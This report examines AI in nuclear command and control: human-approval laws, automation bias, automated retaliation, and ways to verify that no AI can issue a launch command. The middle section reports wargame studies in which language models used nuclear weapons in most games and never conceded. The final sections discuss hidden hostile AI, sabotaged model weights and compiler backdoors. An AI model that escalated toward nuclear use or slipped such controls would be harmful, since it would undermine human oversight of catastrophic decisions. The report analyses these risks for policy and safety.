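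Section 1638 of the 2024 act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the way weapon systems function, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of ...". The section does not define a positive human action, set up a test or provide a penalty. The Air Force's rule that software must receive two human affirmations before launch or release is much more specific. The act's wording on human action applies only once the president has decided, so it does not cover the warning or advice that led to the decision.

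The February 2026 statement came during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a *Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a senior defence official said that policy still required a "human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" and that there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI". The May report is broader because it restores the word "informing", which plausibly covers early warning. Even so, an officer who passes on an AI assessment without checking it might count as a human in the loop.

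Congress considered tighter rules in 2026. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a legislation tracker's summary of the Senate committee's bill, describes a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch, along with testing and human oversight rules for AI in weapons. A separate Senate bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. If a president accepted an AI system's recommendation to launch and an AI system then sent the commands, the second ban would apply, but the first might not.

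The House committee wanted to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then also cover software that helps people choose targets. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the directive's requirement for human judgment over the use of force does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop.

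On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. Such negotiations can change or remove provisions in a committee's bill, so the earlier versions show what lawmakers were considering but not what the law will require.

Self-imposed limits also depend on officials following them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding, published in October, that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The finding concerns military AI in general, and nuclear programmes may be stricter, but it weakens the assumption that officials will follow written limits.

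### When approval becomes a formality

Critics accept that a person would make the final decision, but they question what that person would know. Lin describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader's approval satisfies the promise of a human in the loop. But if the warning, the options and the estimate of the time remaining all come from the same system, the leader has no independent reason to refuse.

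*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision times and automation bias lead human supervisors to approve a system's output without properly checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. The paper makes this claim about military systems in general, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments in settings very different from nuclear command.

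In a classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their instruments contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than missile-warning officers, so the percentages do not apply to those officers. The pattern is still worrying, because students without the aid were better at noticing what it missed.

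Deference to AI also varies with experience. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without improving their ability to judge its advice.

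Experiments with language models also raise concerns about the quality of their advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in, even when it was losing.

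An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), had five models each control eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Neither experiment shows that a model would push a real president towards war. The models played leaders in invented crises where their decisions had no real consequences, and newer models may behave differently.

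In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how a particular leader would behave.

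Peters cites the 95% figure as a reason to keep the launch decision away from computers, but it also counts against the forecasting tool that Peters recommends. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises. A model that predicts nuclear use in nearly every crisis might lead commanders to believe that the enemy is about to strike, which would give them a reason to strike first.

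AI could also remove clues that people have used to catch errors. A model designed to merge conflicting data into one clear summary might have hidden the mismatched missile counts that made officers suspicious in June 1980. Lin similarly argues that an AI system that saw only sensor data would almost certainly have reported the training tape that caused the 1979 alarm as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack.

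### Independent evidence and a one-way veto

Defenders of human approval can reply that these are arguments about design. A president needs at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the AI, and a display that makes clear how much an alarm is worth. Bayes' rule shows why both matter. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the sensor detects a real one and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then:

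P(attack | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real when the chance of an attack that day is one in a million and when it is one in 1,000.

| Evidence | Quiet day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 99% | Over 99.9% |
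| Two sensors, with the second repeating one false alarm in ten | 9% | 99% |

On a quiet day, an alarm from this excellent sensor is almost certainly false. If a screen displayed "99%", that figure would measure how well the sensor detects attacks, but a tired officer could easily read it as the chance that missiles were coming. The 99.9% reported in the 1960 moon alarm was no better a guide to that chance.

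The second sensor loses much of its benefit if it shares even a tenth of its false alarms with the first. One AI model that processes both infrared and radar data could easily cause such shared false alarms. A stricter design would let the AI process both but also send each sensor's data to officers through separate, conventional software.

The crisis column is less reassuring because the same alarm is far more convincing when people already expect an attack. That expectation comes from political judgment, which no sensor can supply. If it also comes from an AI model, an error in the model's assessment of the crisis makes every later alarm look more credible. Officials could reduce this danger by recording their own judgment before seeing the model's, so they would at least notice when they had changed their minds.

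Another safeguard is to let AI delay or veto a nuclear action but never start one. An AI monitor might require a second check because a sensor looks faulty. A wrong veto cannot launch a missile, but can prevent a legitimate launch. A ten-minute delay could have the same effect if an attack would destroy missiles in their silos within minutes. An enemy that knew the rule would have good reason to feed the monitor false signs of a fault.

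Designers could cap the delay and let the president override it, but that would return the problem to a person in a hurry. People might also treat the absence of a veto as approval, much as the students missed events that their automated aid had not flagged. The rule works best for forces that can wait, such as submarines, which supports Lin's view that AI policy and nuclear posture should be considered together.

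### Fail-safe reviews

Someone outside the programme must also check whether these safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The American model dates from December 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a five-person committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee examined whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a genuine order promptly, and recommended improvements.

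Congress ordered a new independent review in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, citing cyber, space and information threats that had emerged since 1990. The review was to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. Its scope was much wider than that of an NSCCA, which examines particular software. A fail-safe reviewer can trace a false report from a satellite to the president's briefing and ask at each step who could stop it. No public version of the findings appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI.

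In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI undermines three assumptions behind such reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test and validate the technology. The objections to the first and third restate the problem of certifying learned components. The second is harder for a reviewer to investigate, because a command post can have the right number of officers, all following procedure, even when everything they believe about the attack comes from a model.

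Reviewers could test that dependence by running exercises in which the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and recording how many officers notice, how long they take and what evidence they use. An exercise would not reproduce the fear of a real attack, but it would at least show whether trained crews can overrule the particular system they use.

The Initiative also points out that commercial firms drive much of AI's development, that people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, as well as access to systems that are not officially nuclear, such as an intelligence model whose reports reach the president during a crisis. Timing is also a problem, because the two American reviews came about three decades apart, while a commercial supplier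 may replace a model several times a year.

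## The case for automatic retaliation, and what its software would have to prove

Human approval only helps if people have time to think. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are taking that time away. They suggest that the United States may need an AI system that could detect a nuclear attack and order a response the president had approved in advance. Few specialists want to automate nuclear launch, and doing so would contradict current American policy on human control. But the proposal rests on ordinary deterrence theory. A state is less likely to attack if it is sure of retaliation, even when the victim's leaders are dead or confused.

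### Less time to decide

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Lowther and McGiffin put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile at about 15. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and take winding routes, so sensors may detect them late or not at all. A rival might be tempted to attack if it expected to finish before the president could respond.

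At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers a little over 500 km in six minutes. One fired from a ship in the Atlantic could reach Washington in that time, but not the missile silos in Montana. A six-minute attack therefore mainly threatens the leadership, and most of the retaliatory forces would survive it.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place fast missiles near its rivals' borders and hope that the shared danger would lead them to negotiate.

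The fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, match it to a response the president had approved in advance for that kind of attack, and send the order. This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, because the software would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons.

The article recommends less than its title suggests. Lowther and McGiffin write that an automated system "may be necessary" and that whether America builds one is "not our primary concern". They admit that AI cannot learn nuclear war through repetition, as a program learns the board game Go, and that it might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". Their firmest conclusion is that the existing modernisation plan does not solve the problem of shrinking decision time. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand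 More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

### An experiment on automated threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested a related idea, that people are more likely to believe a nuclear threat if a computer will carry it out. A leader's threat against another nuclear-armed state is usually hard to believe, because acting on it would be suicidal. A computer follows its rules regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers wrote the rules to account for them.

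The experiment used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Russia keeps human control over the launch, and in the other AI systems will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft.

| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
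|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower; strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of the British parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

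The first study told respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later studies dropped that sentence, since a real system might include an override. There were too few members of parliament to split into groups, so they read both versions of the threat.

Automation made the members of parliament more willing to back down but did not change their estimate of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of that estimate, or thought automation would be an easier excuse to give voters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarises the automated threats as both more credible and more effective, but omits that the members' estimate of the danger did not change.

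Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend it, but they warn that some states may find it tempting. Their scenario differs from the one that worries Lowther and McGiffin, because Russia uses the threat to protect an invasion rather than to deter a nuclear attack on itself. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real adversary would have to find out for itself.

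### Which parts of Perimeter are automatic

The Soviet Union planned from the early 1970s to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that made transmission possible. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership could order a launch. If a reserve command post detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff, it could issue the order itself.

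Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one channel for delivering that order. It uses command missiles that fly over the country and broadcast it to the surviving forces.

| Function | Automatic or human | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting missiles and raising an alarm | Mostly automatic, with officers assessing the alarm | Whether the largest alarms go to the General Staff before officers have assessed them |
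| Issuing the preliminary command | Human | Whether the Soviet procedure still applies |
| Detecting explosions and lost communications | Sensors and communications equipment | How much officers check the readings |
| Ordering a launch from the reserve post | Human in Soviet times | Whether a person is still necessary |
| Broadcasting the order from a command missile | Automatic after the missile's launch | How well it would work during an attack |
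| Launching the surviving silo missiles | Automatic, without action by their crews | How many would survive |

TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* includes the journalist David Hoffman's account of three duty officers in a deep bunker who would have had to decide whether to fire the command missiles. A Soviet official complained in a memorandum that leaders had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automatic version. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary it was on. According to Podvig, the Soviet system never operated in that mode.

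Russia has since modernised one of the reserve posts, inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on procurement records from 2018 to 2024, which list orders for more than 600 km of electric cable. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) objects to the word "reactivated" because the system had never been switched off. Cable orders cannot show whether an officer still has to approve a launch.

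Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system can operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) explains that an officer makes the final decision in the automated mode, while in the automatic mode no further human decision is necessary once the leadership switches the system on. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Russian opposition figure, considers the difference enormous.

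Podvig thinks that if an officer deep inside a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, wiring the light to the key would make fairly little difference. He worries more about automating the assessment of the original warning and the preliminary command. Khalin's remark is one man's account of what the system can do, and no public document shows which mode Russia uses. There is also no public evidence that Perimeter contains a learned component.

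The United States has dealt with the same problem by giving more people authority to launch. Blair (1993) reported that American commanders had traditionally held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Minuteman missiles do have an automatic fallback. If a launch crew fails to answer a routine prompt, the missiles start monitoring for commands from an aircraft, but TWZ explains that they still need a valid launch code.

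### Poseidon

Much less is known about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo. Lowther and McGiffin list it among the weapons that could defeat the American command system before that system responded. Poseidon has no crew, and most radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so it must navigate automatically for at least part of its journey. People presumably decide whether to launch it, since no public evidence suggests otherwise. It is unknown whether the torpedo can choose a different target, whether its operators can recall it, or what it does when it loses contact.

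Horowitz and colleagues expected some states to want torpedoes that could evade defences or select targets on their own, but warned that owners might lose control of uncrewed nuclear vehicles. The ability to recall a torpedo is especially important because it travels slowly. Even at 100 km an hour, it would need 50 hours to travel 5,000 km, and the crisis might end during the voyage. If it continued unless recalled, it would treat the absence of a message as consent, a kind of design that the US Air Force's software manual discourages. If it turned back whenever it lost contact, an enemy could stop it by jamming the signal.

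### The double burden of proof

The owner of an automatic retaliation system needs evidence that it will never fire on a false alarm, and the adversary has to believe that it will fire after a real attack, but neither can test the system in use.

The owner could run the software in the background, connected to the real sensors but not to the missiles, and count how often it would have fired. If it ran for 30 peaceful years without a mistake, the calculation used for clean test runs would give the owner 99% confidence only that mistaken launches would happen less than about once every 6.5 years. Showing that they would happen less than once every 1,000 years would take 4,600 years without a mistake. Running extra copies would not shorten this, because they would all receive the same sensor data.

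Podvig reports that Soviet designers required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Such a requirement can guide a design, but no test could confirm that the finished system meets it.

An adversary has even less evidence. A test flight can show that a command missile works, but not that the software would order its launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable with demonstrations, public announcements and private messages, but a bluffing state could do the same. Khalin's article may be an accurate description, a boast or a deliberate signal. The owner also has good reason to keep the exact trigger conditions secret, because an enemy who knew them could avoid or fake them.

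Making the system safer can make it a less convincing deterrent. If two sensors must agree before a launch, false alarms become rarer, but an attacker may be able to prevent retaliation by disabling one sensor. If either sensor is enough, that attack no longer works, but a fault in either one can start a war. Like the two-sensor rule, a human override makes a mistaken launch less likely but can weaken deterrence, because the adversary may hope that the person will hesitate.

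### How often an alarm would be true

To illustrate how strict the rule would have to be, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. Suppose also that the sensor matches the one in the Bayes' rule example, detecting 99% of attacks and giving one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. NORAD's computers gave false alarms far more often than that in 1979 and 1980.

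Over ten million days, the sensor would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be true. If the sensor launched missiles automatically, about ten of every eleven launches would be unprovoked nuclear attacks.

The table adds a second sensor of the same quality:

| Launch rule | True alarms | Average time between mistaken launches | Attacks missed |
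|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% | 27 years | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two independent sensors | 5% | 14 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both sensors, independent | 99.9% | 270,000 years | 2 in 100 |
| Both sensors, with the second repeating one in ten of the first's false alarms | 50% | 270 years | 2 in 100 |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes mistaken launches 10,000 times rarer than relying on one, provided their false alarms are independent. If the second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, mistaken launches are only 10 times rarer.

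The owner would also struggle to show that the sensors were independent. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came from a fault it shared with the second, the owner would have to observe 44 false alarms from the first sensor with none repeated by the second. At one false alarm every 27 years, that would take about 1,200 years. Engineers would have to base the case for independence on the sensors' design instead.

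### The Petrov alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very tense, partly because the Americans were about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

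Petrov knew the system's weaknesses. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs, and says the system entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He also expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, though according to Physics Today it would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

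With the illustrative figures, a satellite alarm alone has a 9% chance of being true. If a radar that detects 99% of attacks then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But an automatic system designed to respond within six minutes might have to fire before the radar could contradict the satellite. The threat that makes automation attractive can therefore also remove one of the best protections against a false alarm.

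A system that launched on satellite warning alone would have started a nuclear war that night, but one that followed the rules of the Soviet reserve post would not have launched, because there had been no preliminary command and no nuclear explosions. The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong, because several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and the worst immediate result would probably have been a preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous, since it would have removed one of the barriers to a launch.

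Another Soviet error shows more clearly what people can add. The missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake, and Podvig reports that only one missile division followed procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, whereas automatic equipment would have obeyed the command in every division. A supporter of automation could reply that the same officers might have ignored a real command.

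### Would automation make war less likely?

Opponents argue that automatic retaliation could cause the war it is supposed to deter. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) answered Lowther and McGiffin within a month, arguing that the United States should not revive the idea. If two rivals both automated retaliation, a false alarm in one country could launch real missiles at the other, whose system would correctly detect an attack and retaliate. One fault would be enough to destroy both countries. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, although the market recovered from its losses in a way that a bombed city could not.

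Hackers or a third country might also fake an attack. And a state that feared a mistaken launch by its rival would have a reason to destroy the rival's command system early in a crisis, an incentive that strategic stability is supposed to exclude. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) takes the opposite approach, recommending that states stop relying on prompt retaliation and install automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled escalation.

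Lowther and McGiffin answer that human control carries risks too. If Russia or China concluded that an American president could not respond in time, it might attack deliberately, and a perfect record on false alarms would not prevent that. The Soviet Perimeter system suggests a better argument, which is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders could wait for confirmation of an attack and were not under pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

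That argument supports retaliating after nuclear explosions, but not launching on warning, and it does not require AI. Trusted officers in a protected bunker could make the decision, and submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later. Horowitz and colleagues expected automation to appeal most to states that doubted their ability to retaliate. Better-protected forces would address that doubt without having to prove that software can recognise an attack. Lowther and McGiffin list better-protected forces as their first alternative, but object that Americans would have to absorb the first strike and that the option would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade.

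## The case that rivals can verify a narrow claim about weapon software

States could agree never to automate a nuclear launch, but each would want evidence that its rivals were keeping the promise. Lin doubts that inspectors could provide it. Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors could try to confirm one claim, such as "no AI can send a launch command", and leave nearly everything else secret. They say a treaty does not have to establish that a rival's software is safe, accurate or free of bugs. Similarly, a person who can walk all the way around a building can check that it has only one entrance without reading the files inside.

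### Open zones and closed zones

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Many experts had treated a weapon as a single block of software, which inspectors would have to read in full in case an AI program was hiding somewhere in it. Mittelsteadt points out that a weapon is really a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing, which send one another commands. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on where one subsystem gets its commands. The procedure has four steps:

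1. The states agree which functions people must control.
2. The host opens the subsystems that perform those functions. Mittelsteadt calls them verification zones.
3. Everything else stays closed. Inspectors assume that these quarantine zones contain AI, whether or not they do.
4. Inspectors trace every command that can enter a verification zone. If one could come from a quarantine zone, they treat the function as open to AI control.

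Because of the assumption in the third step, inspectors do not have to decide whether a secret program counts as AI, and the host does not have to show them the program. The assumption also makes the test strict, because a closed system containing only ordinary code would still fail if it could send the forbidden command.

The simplest way to keep two zones apart is not to connect them. Where they must exchange data, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a small program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI send coordinates to a weapon but block it from sending the instruction to fire. All commands would pass through the checkpoint, so inspectors could concentrate on a short piece of code.

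Mittelsteadt would leave the operating system closed, since states are unlikely to show it to foreigners. This is a serious weakness because an operating system can normally change the memory of any program it runs, so a closed one could alter the open program or send it a command directly. Under Mittelsteadt's own rule, a firing program on a closed operating system counts as taking instructions from a quarantine zone. The open zone would need its own processor, or a kernel small enough for inspectors to read, such as seL4.

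### Tracing a launch command

Mittelsteadt's worked example is a drone. The table applies the same method to an invented and much simplified launch chain.

| Part of the chain | Zone | What it can send onwards | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and planning computers | Closed | Information that people read on a screen | No cable leads to the order terminal |
| Order terminal | Open | An order, after two people operate separate switches | Nothing except the switches can start an order |
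| Communications network | Closed | Messages it has received | It has no key for creating a valid order |
| Targeting computer | Closed | Coordinates | The missile's checkpoint rejects anything else from it |
| Launch post | Open | A launch command, after a valid order and two key turns | The program requires the order and both turns |
| Checkpoint at the missile | Open | The launch command, to the rocket motor | It accepts that command only from the launch post |

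The claim would be true even if every closed part contained a hostile AI, because none of those parts could send a launch command. The warning computer could display a false attack, and the targeting computer could send the wrong coordinates. The network could lose a real order, but it could not forge one because it has no key. Under the Air Force's manual, a converter without a key is trusted for the same reason.

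The claim would be true only if inspectors had found every route to the rocket motor. An aircraft can also launch a Minuteman by radio, so inspectors who traced only the cables from the underground post would miss the receiver. They could also miss a maintenance socket, or a relay that closed the same circuit as a key. Much of the inspection would therefore consist of following wires and counting connectors.

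American weapons already have some of the necessary documentation, because the Air Force requires program offices to trace each critical signal from human intent to the weapon. The Air Force's preference for separate processors and single-purpose components would also make it easier to divide a weapon into zones. But Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide and would need years of redesign. Opening part of a weapon to inspection could also help hackers.

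The claim also does not cover AI that advises the president or chooses the target. States could widen the rule to cover target coordinates, but the targeting computer would then have to become an open zone.

### Looking for AI chips

If a host refuses to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could look for AI chips, which perform many multiplications at once and keep their memory close by. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no link to a computer that has one, AI probably does not control it. Inspecting a circuit board also reveals fewer secrets than reading a program. Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly.

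For launch control, that exception is large, because a network that turned a few sensor readings into a decision to launch could be as small as an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and so needs roughly 13,000 multiplications per answer. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would take 13 millionths of a second. A home-computer chip from the 1970s, which takes perhaps 150 millionths of a second for each low-precision multiplication, would finish in about two seconds.

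Hardware inspection would work better against large language models. A model with 7 billion parameters needs several gigabytes of memory on any processor, so a firing subsystem with only a few megabytes could not hold it. A shortage of memory would be better evidence that no such model is present than the absence of a special chip.

Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that would pick up a processor's radio emissions and signal any change in the usual pattern. Researchers have detected malware this way more than 99% of the time. A nuclear state would have good reason to refuse the sensor, because the same emissions can reveal what a computer is doing, and military engineers shield equipment to suppress them.

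### From the inspected code to the running device

Inspectors who have read the checkpoint's source code and found nothing wrong still have to confirm that the program in the missile was built from that code. National authorities do this by rebuilding the program and comparing the result bit for bit with the one in the missile. Foreign inspectors could use related methods without taking the program home.

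The first requirement is a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same compiler and settings gets an identical executable. Otherwise, two teams that compile the same source code often get slightly different executables, because a compiler may insert the date or arrange the pieces in a different order.

The inspectors can then record the executable's cryptographic hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, the widely used SHA-256 function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing even one letter produces a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a later hash of the checkpoint's program differs from the recorded one, somebody has changed the program.

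SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, so a host would need about that many attempts to find a second program matching a given hash. A host that writes both programs has an easier task, because before the inspection it can search for any harmless program and any harmful one that share a hash. That search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second. But mathematicians sometimes find shortcuts, as they did for SHA-1, an older standard for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for replacing its hash function.

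A hash protects a long secret program better than a short secret number. If inspectors knew everything in a file except an eight-digit code, they could hash the file with each of the 100 million possible codes until one matched. The host would therefore have to keep codes and targets in a file separate from the program, and inspectors would have to confirm that the processor could never run that file as instructions.

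Secure boot checks a device's program each time the device starts. The device will not run a program without a valid digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. This protects the owner from intruders but gives a foreign inspector little protection from the owner, who has the key and can sign a different program after the inspection.

Attestation is meant to let an inspector check the program in a device's memory from outside. The inspector sends the device a new random number. A measuring circuit hashes the program, then uses a key locked inside the chip to sign the hash together with the random number. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot replay an old answer.

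| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This source and this compiler produce this executable | Whether the compiler is honest and the device runs the result |
| Matching hash | Two files are almost certainly identical | Whether the file is safe, and whether the device is running it |
| Secure boot | The holder of the key approved the program | Whether the holder also approved another one |
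| Attestation | A chip with a particular key reported this hash after the inspector's request | Whether the chip measured honestly, and whether it is the one in the missile |

None of the four can show that a program is safe. The program NORAD was running during the false alarm of 3 June 1980 would have matched its approved hash, even though it lacked an error check. The weights of a neural network sabotaged before approval would also match their approved hash.

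### Where trust has to start

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that even a careful reading of source code can miss sabotage. He described a compiler that adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the addition, so Thompson added a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks into any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker can then delete both from the source code. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the source code, but each new compiler would still contain both tricks because the old one inserted them.

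A host and an inspector who used that compiler would get executables with matching hashes, and both could contain the same hidden function. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people who used untrusted code.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test for such a compiler. Inspectors compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. They compare this second result with the suspect compiler. If the build is reproducible and nobody has tampered with either compiler, the two should match bit for bit. The test misses a trick that both compilers contain, but a shared trick would be less likely if each side to a treaty supplied one of the compilers.

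Hardware is harder to check. Thompson warned that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed change to microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to find. A measuring circuit that had been tampered with could report the approved hash regardless of what was in memory. Attestation therefore shifts the need for trust from the program to the chip. Inspectors still need at least one component that they can physically examine or that the host had no opportunity to alter.

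### What the December 2026 warnings may mean

Secure boot and attestation also depend on the mathematics behind digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

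The companies did not name the weak algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that a common family of signature and encryption methods based on 256-bit elliptic curves is probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger alternatives.

If Valsorda is right, an attestation device that used one of these curves would provide little assurance, because an attacker could work out its secret key from public information and sign a false report. If secure boot used one of these curves, an intruder could work out the signing key in the same way and sign a malicious program. Plain hash comparison might be unaffected, since the companies' statement does not mention hash functions and there is no public evidence of a new weakness in SHA-256.

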